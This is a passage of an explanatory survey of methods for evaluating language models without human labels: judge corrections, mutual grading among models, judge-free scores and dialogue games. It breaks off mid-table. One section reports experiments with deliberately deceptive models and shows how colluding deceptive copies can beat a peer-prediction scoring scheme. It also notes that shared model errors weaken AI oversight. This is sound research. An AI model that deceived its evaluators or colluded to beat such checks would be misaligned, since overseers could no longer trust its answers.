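A judge can have high agreement with the true verdicts and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a judge approves 95% of its answers at random. The judge agrees with the true verdicts on 90.5% of answers, and its average score is correct. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with the true ones, so the tester needs as many human labels as without the judge. The tester also cannot know that the average is correct without checking it against human labels.

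Dorner and colleagues compared the theory with results on MMLU and MT-Bench. When the judge gave a simple right-or-wrong verdict, using it saved less than half the human labels in every case except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The savings were often well below half, especially on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the savings somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, they slightly exceeded half when evaluating Llama 3 70B but stayed below half for the stronger Claude 3.5.

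The models in these experiments are old, but the theorem applies to any models as long as its conditions hold. They can fail in a close pairwise contest, where a model wins about 50% of the time and a judge may agree with people 80% of the time. The limit of one half then does not apply, but the saving still depends on ρ² and is only 36% at 80% agreement.

A judge that is more accurate than the model can reduce the number of human labels needed further. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, each label can provide at most four times as much information, rather than two, which reduces the labels needed by up to 75%. A judge can be more accurate than the model when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when the judge has a correct reference answer, though someone may have to pay for the reference. Sampling separately from different groups of questions could also get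 around the limit, but Dorner and colleagues found that it rarely helped by more than a factor of two for leading models.

### What the methods have saved in practice

Gao, Xu and colleagues made an early attempt in 2024 to correct win rates for judge error. One of their two methods draws plausible values of a, b and w 10,000 times and solves the win-rate formula for each draw, so the final estimate reflects uncertainty in all three. The other infers the judges' accuracy from the agreement among their verdicts, with or without human labels.

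The corrections had mixed results when the human labels came from other comparisons. On summaries, the uncorrected judges' win rates were off by 16.7 points on average, and the corrections reduced this error to between 11.0 and 11.5 points. On HANNA, a set of stories, every version of the correction raised the error above the original 7.9 points. When the labels came from the comparison itself, the correction generally required human labels for about 30% of the items before it reliably helped.

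For the summaries, that means people judge 30 of the 100 comparisons between two models. The researchers measured improvement against the uncorrected judge, so their results don't show whether the correction was better than counting the human verdicts alone. A win rate based on human verdicts on 30 randomly chosen comparisons is off by at most about seven points on average, which is already much less than the error of the uncorrected judges.

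*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of correction to whole rankings, without assuming the Bradley-Terry formula. A statistical model predicts people's preferences and can use a judge's verdict as one of its inputs. The method corrects the ranking using the differences between these predictions and actual human votes, giving more weight to types of comparison that people rarely labelled. In simulations, 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores in 85% to 97% of runs with this correction, compared with 5% to 20% without it.

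The correction made the intervals far more trustworthy, but the evidence that it reduces human work is weaker. Frauen and colleagues also calculated which comparisons people should label first. For average win rates, this lowered the squared error to 0.130, from 0.141 with random choice. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so this would save about 8% of them, but the difference was within the margin of error. More accurate judges improved the estimates, but the researchers simulated these judges by adding noise to the true preferences. A real judge with a consistent bias toward certain styles might help less.

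PRECISE, a version of prediction-powered inference developed at Amazon, has been tested in a working product. The test evaluated product search instead of language models, but the statistical problem is the same. The score is the share of the top few results that are relevant to the shopper's query. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports that 30 labelled queries gave a standard error of 4.45 points alone and 3.50 when combined with Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 more queries. Since variance usually falls in proportion to sample size, reaching 3.50 with labelled queries alone would take about 49 of them, so PRECISE needed 38% fewer.

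Even that gain is uncertain. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026), the full account of the method, gives the same figure of 3.50 in one place but 4.45 in another for what appears to be the same set-up, and 4.45 would mean no gain.

In the product test, experts spent two hours labelling 100 queries for three versions of the search system, two of them new, and Claude judged another 8,400. The uncorrected judge scored all three versions about 20 points higher than the experts did and narrowly ranked the second new version first. PRECISE ranked the first new version ahead when it counted the top four results, and a live test gave the same order: sales rose 4.07% with that version and 1.74% with the other. But the experts' labels alone also gave that order. When PRECISE counted only the top one or two results, it put the second new version ahead by 0.1 or 0.2 points. The test therefore doesn't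 show that adding the judge's verdicts led to a better decision.

Claude 3 Sonnet's 60,000 verdicts cost $946 and helped about as much as labelling 19 more queries, which experts working at the pace of the product test could do in under half an hour. Divekar found that 3,000 judged queries were nearly as good, which would cost about $47.

A 38% saving would matter much more for GDPval, where each human comparison takes over an hour. But GDPval's automated grader agreed with people only 66% of the time. If the grader erred equally often in each direction and the models were closely matched, prediction-powered inference would save about 10% of the labels, reducing the 1,980 human comparisons per model to about 1,780.

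## Trials of ranking without an answer key or a single judge

Statistical corrections still need people to label some comparisons, and usually to label them again for each new model. Several research teams have tried to rank models with no human verdicts and no single trusted judge. Most use mutual grading, in which a group of models judges answers and a formula combines the verdicts. Others compute a score directly from a model's text or internal numbers, without using any model as a judge.

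### Finding the weakest of three models

*Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) bases its ranking method on the idea that an expert and a moderately knowledgeable person can both spot a novice. The method takes three models at a time, has each one grade the other two, and marks down the model that the other two rate lower. Grading can be based on which answer is closer to the judge's own, without asking the judge for an opinion.

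Suppose three models answer five questions. Model A is right on questions 1 to 4, B on 1 to 3, and C on 3 and 4, and no two wrong answers are the same. A's answers match B's three times and C's twice, so A votes against C. B's answers match A's three times and C's once, so B also votes against C. C votes against B. With two of the three votes against C, the method correctly identifies it as the weakest model without an answer key.

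It would have failed if B had been right on questions 3 to 5 instead. A would then have matched B and C twice each and had no reason to prefer either. Dhurandhar and colleagues proved a condition that rules out such failures. Let a₁ and a₂ be the accuracies of the two better models and a₃ that of the weakest, and let m be the largest share of questions on which two models give the same wrong answer. The vote is certain to go against the weakest model if

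$$a_3 < a_1 + a_2 - 1 - m$$

The sum a₁ + a₂ − 1 is the smallest possible fraction of questions that the two better models both answer correctly. In the example it is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4, which equals C's accuracy, so the result depends on which questions B gets right. The method can still succeed when the condition fails, as it did in the first version of the example.

A quick version of the method ranks many models by dropping the weakest of three, adding the next model and repeating. A slower version compares every possible triplet. It gives each model a reputation based on how many other models it beats, weights the votes by reputation, and recalculates until the reputations stop changing.

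Dhurandhar and colleagues tested both versions on 40 models' summaries of 3,000 articles from each of two news collections. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true ranking, the slower version scored 0.89 and 0.88. Treating the most common phrases in all the summaries as the reference scored 0.81 and 0.79. However, each model voted for the summary that shared more word pairs with its own, and the "true" ranking was also based on shared word pairs, counted against a reference summary. The test therefore shows that other models' summaries can replace a reference summary in word-overlap scoring, which is a weak measure of quality.

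In a smaller test, three people chose the best of four chat models' answers to each of 100 prompts. The method's ranking matched theirs on the best and worst models but swapped the middle two.

The method performs very poorly when a question has few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, a weak model that wrongly answers "no" will favour any other model that answers "no", so weak models favour each other. The term m in the condition represents this effect, and the method is safe only if m is small.

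### Estimating how reliable each judge is

A panel usually contains both good and bad judges. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a reliability term to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the same calculation estimates the strength of the models and the quality of the judges. If s is a model's strength and γ is a judge's reliability, the probability that judge k prefers model i to model j is

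$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)}}$$

In one panel, Kimi K2 had an estimated γ of 3.51 and a small DeepSeek-R1 model built on Llama 70B had an estimated γ of 0.046. If one model is 0.5 points stronger than another, Kimi picks the stronger one 85% of the time and the DeepSeek judge picks it 51% of the time. The DeepSeek judge's verdicts are nearly random, so they barely affect the ranking.

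The calculation uses no correct answers. It searches for the model strengths and judge reliabilities that together make the panel's verdicts most probable. A judge gets a high γ if its verdicts follow the ranking that best fits all the verdicts. As Xu and colleagues point out, γ therefore measures how sharply a judge separates models along the panel's ranking, not whether the judge is right.

The method was tested on 20 older models from Chatbot Arena, with ten judges. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.9955 with the ranking by human votes, compared with 0.9699 when every judge counted equally. By the standard formula for rank correlation, these figures imply that the typical model was about half a place from its human rank instead of 1.4 places. GPT-4 moved from third to first, but its score was 0.728 to Claude-v1's 0.725, a difference much smaller than the margin of error.

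The gain from weighting judges should be larger when most of them are poor. In a panel of six weaker and two stronger judges, weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. The reference ranking came from applying the same weighted method to the full data, so the comparison favours weighting.

The method is also meant to give accurate confidence intervals, and in simulations its 95% intervals contained the true strengths about 95% of the time. Intervals from the ordinary formula contained them less often as the number of comparisons grew, because they narrowed around a biased estimate. However, the simulated judges followed the new formula exactly and made their errors independently of one another.

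*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects each judge's ratings instead of weighting the judges. A small neural network compares the two candidate answers with each other and with the judge's own answer to the same prompt, then adjusts how much the verdict changes the models' ratings. The researchers trained the network to bring each of ten judges' ratings closer to the average of all ten.

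On 100 new prompts, the judges' average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Before the correction, judges rated their own answers from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' average. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above. Disagreement between judges also fell by more than half, but the training aimed to reduce it, so the drop is not evidence that the ratings became more accurate.

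### Choosing judges by examination

A tester can also remove poor judges before the grading starts. An earlier system, PRE, compared candidate judges with human labels, which cost about $115. *Auto-PRE* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaced the labels with three automatic tests that cost less than a dollar.

The first test measures how often a judge keeps its verdict when two answers swap places. The second pairs a relevant but plainly written answer with a polished answer to a slightly different question. For example, GPT-4 turned a question about the best fantasy football platform into one about fantasy baseball apps. A good judge should prefer the relevant answer. The third test checks whether the judge is more confident about easy pairs, such as GPT-4 against the much weaker RWKV-7B, than about hard ones, such as GPT-4 against Claude. The tester therefore has to know beforehand roughly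 how strong a few models are.

A judge must beat the average of the candidates to pass either of the first two tests. The table shows how often different choices from seven candidates agreed with human preferences between two answers.

| Judges | Summaries (%) | Open questions (%) | Dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 74.0 | 75.4 | 74.1 |
| Chosen with human labels | 74.2 | 78.0 | 80.9 |
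| Chosen by Auto-PRE | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4 alone | 73.7 | 78.2 | 80.9 |

Choosing judges with automatic tests produced a panel at least as good as choosing them with human labels. But every Auto-PRE panel included GPT-4, and the panel for open questions had only one other model. Most of the improvement over the full panel seems to come from dropping weak judges, since GPT-4 alone did almost as well. Versions of the panel that cost 90% less than GPT-4 lost about half a percentage point of accuracy.

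GPT-4 also favored GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, more than the panel did. Chen and colleagues looked at cases where people had preferred a rival model's answer or called a tie. In these cases, GPT-4 chose GPT-3.5's answer 84% of the time for summaries and 88% for open questions, compared with 65% and 74% for the panel.

A biased judge can still pass all three tests. If it prefers answers with headings whenever both answers are relevant, it will keep that preference when the answers swap places, reject off-topic answers, and be more confident about easy pairs.

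### Leagues of models

In *League of LLMs*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) let models write the questions as well as grade the answers. Eight models take turns setting a question and supplying a reference answer. The other seven answer it, and every model grades all the answers except its own. Because the questions are new each time, a model is less likely to have seen them in training. A full round costs about $2 in mathematics and $3 in programming.

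After five rounds in each subject, the league's mathematics ranking correlated at 0.74 with MATH500 and 0.71 with the AIME 2024 competition. Its programming ranking correlated at 0.93 with LiveCodeBench and 0.81 with HumanEval. These benchmarks use answer keys or program tests, so agreement with them is better evidence than agreement with another judge. However, the comparison covers only eight models and 40 questions per subject.

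The results were only moderately stable. Guo and colleagues report a consistency of 70.7% for the top four places. If this figure is the average overlap between two lists of four, lists drawn at random from eight models would overlap by 50% on average.

The league also produced information that an ordinary benchmark does not. The model o3-mini was good at solving programming problems but wrote some of the easiest ones. In 22 of 280 mathematics answers, models applied a memorised solution from a similar but different question.

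Some human work remained, as at least three people checked every question and reference answer. They found no unsolvable or inconsistent items. Removing the reference answers from the judges' prompts left the rankings largely the same, which suggests that the judges could solve most of the questions themselves.

Three OpenAI models scored answers from OpenAI models at 79.9 out of 100 on average and other answers at 70.9. The gap may be due to favouritism, or OpenAI's answers may have been better.

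Mutual ranking works less well on single questions. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models from OpenAI and Anthropic each ranked all six answers to a question, including their own, without seeing which model had written each one. The researchers combined the rankings with the Kemeny-Young method, which finds the order that conflicts with the fewest of the judges' pairwise preferences. On one set of general questions, the average correlation with the human ranking was 0.367 for the combined order and 0.313 for the best single judge.

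Both figures are low partly because the judges' rankings were compared with Arena's overall human ranking of the six models. Nobody had ranked the answers to these questions. The best model overall doesn't write the best answer every time, so even a perfect judge would have scored well below 1. Combining the judges helped, but the experiment does not show how accurate they were on individual answers. Agreement was strongest in mathematics and weaker in creative writing.

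### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

A confident false answer may fool a judge that is weaker than the models under test. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction instead of asking for a verdict. The method comes from research on how to get honest reports from people when nobody can check them. It scores an answer by how much it helps a small model, called the expert, predict what another participant wrote.

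For each pair of participants, the expert first estimates the probability of one participant's answer, called the target, from the question alone. It then reads the other participant's answer, called the source, and estimates the probability of the target again. The source earns

$$\log P(\text{target} \mid \text{source}) - \log P(\text{target})$$

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 10% at first and 40% after reading the source's answer. The source scores log 4, or 1.39 points. If a misleading answer lowers the probability to 5%, the source scores log 0.5, or −0.69. A vague answer leaves the probability unchanged and scores 0. Each participant plays both roles with every other participant, and its final score is its average score as a source.

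Qiu and colleagues prove that, under this method, no participant can expect to gain by lying or leaving information out if all the others report honestly and all participants and experts start from the same beliefs about how answers are related. They also prove an approximate version for participants with different beliefs, as long as there are many participants and experts drawn from the same population. These guarantees apply only to models that are trying to earn a high score, so experiments are needed to show whether the method is useful for ranking ordinary models.

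The experiments used about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects. In one, an honest and a deliberately deceptive copy of Qwen2.5 7B answered the same questions. With an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of the questions. Small experts often did better than large ones. A large expert can work out much of the answer on its own, so it relies less on the source, and a false source does less damage to its prediction. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size ratio was above 100.

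Peer prediction is better at catching deception than at picking the correct answer. The correlation between its scores and the correctness of single answers was 0.19 with its best expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary judge of that size. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

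The guarantee covers one participant who lies alone, but not collusion. If several participants tell the same false story, each one's answer helps the expert predict the others', and they all earn points. Qiu and colleagues tested this with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest copies scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

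This can happen without collusion, because if several models have learned the same falsehood, their answers predict one another just as well as coordinated false answers would.

### What happens when the judges share errors

Mutual grading depends on models making different errors. Suppose five judges are each right on 70% of comparisons. Their majority vote is right 84% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge, if they all make the same errors.

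When judges share some errors and make others independently, the accuracy of their majority vote has a ceiling. Suppose a fault misleads all five judges on 20% of comparisons, and on the rest each is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. Each judge is right on 70% of all comparisons, and the majority is right on 79%. Adding more judges could never raise the majority's accuracy above 80%.

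Two studies from 2025 suggest that shared errors are common. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different developers.

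Goel, Strüber and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models make more similar mistakes as they improve. Judges in their study gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A panel of the strongest judges from several companies may therefore be less varied than it looks.

These figures weaken the guarantee of the triplet method. If the two better models are right on 80% and 70% of questions and no wrong answers coincide, the method is certain to identify any third model with accuracy below 50% as the worst. But if the third model and one of the others are both wrong on 25% of questions, and give the same wrong answer to 60% of those, then m is at least 0.15 and the guarantee covers only models with accuracy below 35%.

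A preference for a particular style can mislead a panel in the same way. In Soumik's experiments, four of five judges strongly preferred answers formatted in markdown. Suppose a similar panel grades three models, A, B and C. Only B uses markdown, which it does in every answer, and four of the judges add a point for it.

| Model | Deserved grade, given by the fifth judge | Grade from each of the other four | Panel average |
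|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| B | 7.5 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| C | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The panel ranks B first, and four of its five judges agree completely. Only the fifth judge is accurate, but the methods above would treat its disagreement as error. Judge-aware ranking would tend to give it a lower reliability because its verdicts conflict with the ranking that fits most of the data. UDA would pull its ratings toward the other judges'. Either correction would move the panel average for B closer to 8.5.

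Xu and colleagues leave correlated errors to future work, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a bias shared by most judges turns their consensus into a "bias average". Guo and colleagues accept that models with the same blind spots may make the same mistakes. The tester cannot detect a shared bias from agreement among the judges, and so needs outside evidence, such as human verdicts on a sample or questions with known answers.

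### Scores computed without a judge

Scoring models without a judge avoids bias from a judge's taste. The table lists three kinds of score that a program can compute directly.

| Score | What it measures | Models it can be applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase overlap | How closely short answers resemble a large set of accepted answers | Any model that produces text, including base models |
| Internal states | Whether one answer is likely to be correct | Models whose internal numbers the tester can read |
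| Loss on unseen text | How well a model predicts text it has not seen | Models that reveal the probability of each piece of a given text |

Imajo, Hirano and colleagues (2025) developed the phrase-overlap score for Japanese in *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis*. They wrote 50 short questions from the school curriculum, such as what renewable energy is, and a sample answer of about 100 characters for each. Three large models then each generated a million answers to every question. The researchers removed wrong answers with hand-written rules. For the question about how often the hands of a clock overlap in a day, the rules keep only answers that contain "22". The researchers also removed any answer with a five-character sequence that appeared in no other answer, since such sequences are often errors. They kept 1,000 answers per question.

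The final score averages three parts. "Fluency" is higher when an answer uses character sequences that are common in the accepted answers. "Truthfulness" is roughly the share of an answer's three-character sequences that appear in at least 0.5% of the accepted answers. "Helpfulness" checks for required words, which for superconductivity include "temperature", "resistance", "zero" and "magnetic". Scores fall once an answer passes 100 characters, so padding doesn't raise them.

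The program can check less than the names suggest. For example, a sentence claiming that resistance never reaches zero at any temperature or in any magnetic field contains all four required words but is false. Its unusual wording might lower the other two parts of the score, but no part tests whether the sentence is true.

Imajo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between their scores and GPT-4o's grades across about 50 models. An inexpensive program can therefore reproduce a judge's scores on short factual answers, but either set of scores could still be biased. GPT-4o saw the sample answer when grading, so both methods judged models against closely related references. The correlations with two established Japanese benchmarks were lower, though still above 0.7. The models also ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

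This score works even on base models, which have not learned to follow instructions and often give judges little to grade. The prompt contains 20 example questions and answers, which give a base model a pattern it can continue. But the method needs questions with a limited range of good answers, and the researchers do not claim that it works for brainstorming or long conversations. It still depends on references. People wrote the sample answers and the filtering rules, and models wrote the 50,000 accepted answers.

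Signals from inside a model can be used to evaluate its answers without reference answers. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) averages these numbers over all the words in an answer and tracks how the average changes from layer to layer. In Qwen2 7B, the average followed a more roundabout path for correct answers, with larger steps but smaller changes of direction.

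One version of their score subtracts the changes of direction from the step sizes. Write M for the distance and A for the angle between the hidden states of two layers, numbered from 0 to L. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M_{l,\,l+1}}{M_{0,L}} - \frac{A_{l,\,l+1}}{A_{0,L}}\right)$$

Dividing each step by the direct distance between the first and last layers, and each turn by the direct angle, makes answers to different questions comparable. If the steps average 0.30 of the direct distance and the turns average 0.20 of the direct angle, the score is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. A higher score means the answer is more likely to be correct. The calculation takes milliseconds and needs no training or labelled answers.

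Wang and colleagues designed this score to flag doubtful answers from one model, and it cannot rank models as it stands. Models differ in their number of layers and in how they represent text, so a score of 0.10 may not mean the same thing in two models. To estimate accuracy from the scores, a tester would have to measure how often answers with a given score are right, which again requires labeled answers. The method also can't be used on commercial models whose developers don't give access to hidden states.

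Loss comes closest to avoiding both of GameEval's objections. The tester gives the model a text and records the probability it assigned to each piece (token) before seeing it. For a text of N tokens,

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

Perplexity is e raised to the loss. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average loss is log 4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. The text serves as the answer key, and because somebody has already written it for another purpose, the references take almost no extra work.

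*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, reports how well the company's base models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. Private code is a sensible choice because a low loss on public text may only mean that the model memorised it. But outsiders can't repeat the test, and the developer has to keep the code out of the training data.

Comparing models from different companies is harder. Models divide text into tokens differently, so a fair comparison must use loss per character or byte. The tester also needs the probability of every token in a chosen text, which many commercial services do not provide. Loss suits base models best, because later training teaches a model to write helpful replies and can make it worse at predicting ordinary text.

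A low loss also doesn't show that a model gives good answers. A model lowers its loss by predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes, and most of the tokens in a text may have little to do with whether its argument is right. Loss can show that one base model predicts text better than another, but a tester who wants to know which assistant explains interest rates more accurately still has to examine their answers.

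## Trials of conversational games as tests

People mostly use language models to complete tasks over several turns of conversation, and a conversational game tests this ability directly. The tester gives a model a role, a goal and a set of rules, lets it talk with other players, and records whether it reaches the goal. Nobody has to write reference answers or judge which of two answers is better.

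A game may still need something like an answer key. If one player has to guess a secret word, the tester needs that word to check the guess. But a word takes almost no work to prepare, and the players can reach it through many different conversations.

### GameEval's three games

Qiao and colleagues tried this in 2023 with three OpenAI models: GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older text-davinci-003. An ordinary scripted program acted as host, announcing each stage of a game and counting the votes. Each player kept a private history, so it could plan without showing its reasoning to the others.

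In Ask-Guess, two copies of one model work together. The answerer receives a secret word, such as "mushroom", and the questioner has 30 rounds of questions to guess it. The answerer must reply truthfully without using the word, and must write "gameover" once the questioner has guessed it. In one version, the answerer first gives a short description as a hint. Each model played 100 games with each of 100 words in both versions.

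| Model | Success (%) | Answerer ended game wrongly (%) | Out of rounds (%) | Answerer used the word (%) | Rounds per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no hint | 92.77 | 2.95 | 0.84 | 2.75 | 4.01 |
| text-davinci-003, no hint | 42.36 | 19.18 | 37.19 | 0.36 | 15.13 |
| ChatGPT, no hint | 40.50 | 3.88 | 49.89 | 4.57 | 13.78 |
| GPT-4, hint | 97.69 | 0.80 | 1.01 | 0.47 | 1.57 |
| text-davinci-003, hint | 82.71 | 9.47 | 1.84 | 5.97 | 4.39 |
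| ChatGPT, hint | 53.39 | 8.13 | 14.63 | 23.21 | 6.01 |

The few remaining games failed for technical reasons. (The paper's running text gives GPT-4's average in games without a hint as 40.1 rounds, but the decimal point is misplaced, since no game could last more than 30.) Qiao and colleagues saw the wide gap between GPT-4 and ChatGPT as an advantage of games, because the two models' MMLU scores were much closer, at 86.4 and 70.

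In SpyFall, five villagers receive one word and a spy receives a related one, such as "iPad" instead of "iPhone", but nobody knows who has which. In each round the players describe their words and then vote one player out. The spy wins by surviving until only two players are left. One model played the spy and another played all five villagers, in 330 games for each combination.

| Spy | Wins against text-davinci-003 (%) | Wins against ChatGPT (%) | Wins against GPT-4 (%) |
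|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70 | 48 | – |
| ChatGPT | 51 | – | 10 |
| text-davinci-003 | – | 37 | 14 |

In TofuKingdom, a Prince must find the Princess among seven other players by questioning them. Those in the Prince's camp tell the truth, those in the Queen's camp lie, and those in the spy's camp may do either. The Prince's final choice decides which camp wins. In each game, each model played all the roles in one camp, and the researchers ran 20 games for each of the six ways to assign the three models to the camps. GPT-4 won 51 of the 120 games, ChatGPT 39 and text-davinci-003 30. If the models were equally good, a spread this wide would occur about 6% of the time, so these results are only weak evidence of a difference.

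GPT-4 did best in every game. Text-davinci-003 was slightly better than ChatGPT at Ask-Guess, but ChatGPT was better at the two games with more players.

### Players who act as judges

The host was a program, but language models still made decisions that affected the scores. In Ask-Guess, the answerer decides whether a guess is right. This takes some judgement because, under its instructions, a phrase such as "a type of apple" also counts as a correct guess for "apple". Without a hint, text-davinci-003 ended 19.18% of its games wrongly. Qiao and colleagues counted these games as failures, so the mistake could not create false successes, but it did stop games that the questioner might have won.

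The answerer's mistakes can account for most of the difference between two models. With a hint, GPT-4 led text-davinci-003 by 15 points. Excluding technical failures and games that the answerer ended wrongly or spoiled by using the word, GPT-4 succeeded in 99.0% of the remaining games and text-davinci-003 in 97.8%. The comparison is rough because the spoiled games may have involved harder words, but it suggests that the two models were about equally good at guessing from a hint and that GPT-4 was better at following the answerer's rules. A combined score suits a tester who cares about both roles, but it does not show which role caused a failure.

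In SpyFall, the opponents decide the result by voting. GPT-4's success as a spy was 70% against one set of villagers and 48% against another, so neither figure describes GPT-4 alone. Chance gives a useful comparison. If every player were equally likely to be voted out, the spy would survive all four votes with probability

$$\frac{5}{6}\times\frac{4}{5}\times\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{2}{3}=\frac{1}{3}$$

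When GPT-4 or ChatGPT played the spy, text-davinci-003's villagers lost much more often than they would have by choosing suspects at random. The spies may have hidden well, or the villagers may have tended to suspect the wrong kind of description. The win rate cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Unlike a judge's verdict, each of these votes is either right or wrong, because every SpyFall game has a real spy. A villager that votes badly tends to lose, whereas a judge that prefers longer answers faces no such penalty. Games therefore reduce the influence of taste, but they do not eliminate evaluator effects, although GameEval lists doing so among its contributions.

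All three models came from OpenAI, so the trial also could not show whether players treat models from different developers alike. Qiao and colleagues tried two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna, but these repeatedly stopped following their roles after a few rounds. The games could not rank models at that level without extra reminders.

### clembench and its game master

clembench, a collection of dialogue games that has run a public leaderboard since 2023, gives more of the work to a program. Schlangen and colleagues call this program the game master. It explains the rules to each player, passes messages between them, checks that every message follows the rules and scores the result.

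One example is Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using it or certain related words. In one game, a copy of Llama 3.1 405B had to describe "ugly" without the words "displeasing", "despicable" and "unattractive". It described something that is not pleasing to the eye, and a second copy guessed "eyesore". The game master told the first copy that the guess was wrong and asked for another clue. The game master is a program that has the secret word, so no player has to decide when the game is over, which removes the problem in Ask-Guess.

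The final score, called the clemscore, is

$$\text{clemscore} = \frac{\%\,\text{played} \times \text{quality}}{100}$$

where "% played" is the share of games that a model finishes without breaking the format rules, and "quality" is its average result from 0 to 100 in the games it finishes. Hakimov, Abdullayeva and colleagues (2024), in *Using Game Play to Investigate Multimodal and Conversational Grounding*, used the score for games with pictures. Claude 3.5 finished 95.33% of its games with a quality of 84.73, so its clemscore was 80.77. InternLM-XC had nearly the same quality, 83.98, but finished only 20.18% of its games and scored 16.95.

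The quality score alone would have been misleading. InternLM-XC finished none of the games in which a player explores a map, and only 10 of the 390 in which one player describes a picture for another to pick out. Half of its quality score therefore came from ten games. The clemscore avoids this problem by treating a formatting failure as a complete failure. This is harsh, because a person would understand a good clue even without "CLUE:" in front of it.

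clembench relies on self-play, in which copies of one model take all the roles. This removes the influence of other developers' models, but the score then describes a pair of players. Suppose a model gives usable clues 90% of the time and its copy solves 50% of those. It succeeds in 45% of games, about the same as a model that does both jobs at 67%. Self-play may also flatter a model that understands its own style of clue better than other players would. Pairing each model with several partners would reveal both problems, at the price of letting the partners affect the score.

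Preparing a test of this kind takes little human work. A simple new game can take two to three hours to write, and most games generate their own new puzzles. Running the 14 text games takes about six hours for a 70-billion-parameter model on two graphics chips.

### The same games in 30 languages

In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) ran 14 of these games in 30 languages, including the 24 official languages of the European Union. Each of nine models played about 400 games per language, for a total of roughly 108,000. At list prices the whole experiment cost $2,949, or less than three cents a game. That total is far below the estimated cost of having people grade one model on GDPval.

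For each language, the study needed translated prompts, feedback messages and rules for reading the replies, but no reference answers. GPT-5.2 translated these files and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked them. Four games also needed word lists, which the researchers either translated or drew from public dictionaries and text collections. Native speakers checked the files in six languages (German, Russian, Chinese, Turkish, Greek and Hungarian) and made only small corrections.

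GPT-5.4 averaged 88.8 across the languages, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 78.9, and the best open model, GLM-5.2, averaged 62.6. The open models did worst in Irish and Maltese, while GPT-5.4 scored about as well in Maltese (92.0) as in English (91.8). The two leaders come from the same developers as the two models that prepared the translations, which may have given them some advantage. This did not create their lead, because they also led in English, where the games needed no translation, with 91.8 and 84.4 against 68.2 for the best open model.

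A program can also introduce a systematic error, so a test can be biased without any judge model. In Clean Up, two players sort objects into the right places together. GPT-5.4 scored 99 or 100 in 28 languages but only 5 in Spanish and Portuguese, and none of the nine models scored above 5 in either language. Hakimov and colleagues attribute a small number of near-zero results to the rules for reading replies, and these scores are almost certainly among them.

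The fault affects the study's conclusion that models scored higher in Serbian (55.8) than in Spanish (54.5) despite having far less Serbian text to learn from. If the models had played Clean Up as well in Spanish as they did in Serbian, the Spanish average would rise by about three points and the order would reverse. A parsing fault is easier to find than a judge's bias because it leaves a visible pattern in the results, and a programmer can repair it. But a person still has to look at the results for each game to find it.

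Each model also played each language only once, with randomness in its replies, so small differences between languages may be noise.

### How opponents change a score

In competitive games, a model's score depends on the other players. The largest recent trial is Kaggle's Game Arena, a public platform for matches between models. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for chess, poker and Werewolf, a hidden-role game like SpyFall. Each pair of models played 40 games of chess and 20,000 hands of poker. The table shows the nine models with published figures for both chess and poker. The chess ratings use a Bradley-Terry fit, and the poker figures are average winnings per 100 hands, in multiples of the larger compulsory bet.

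| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings |
|---|---|---|
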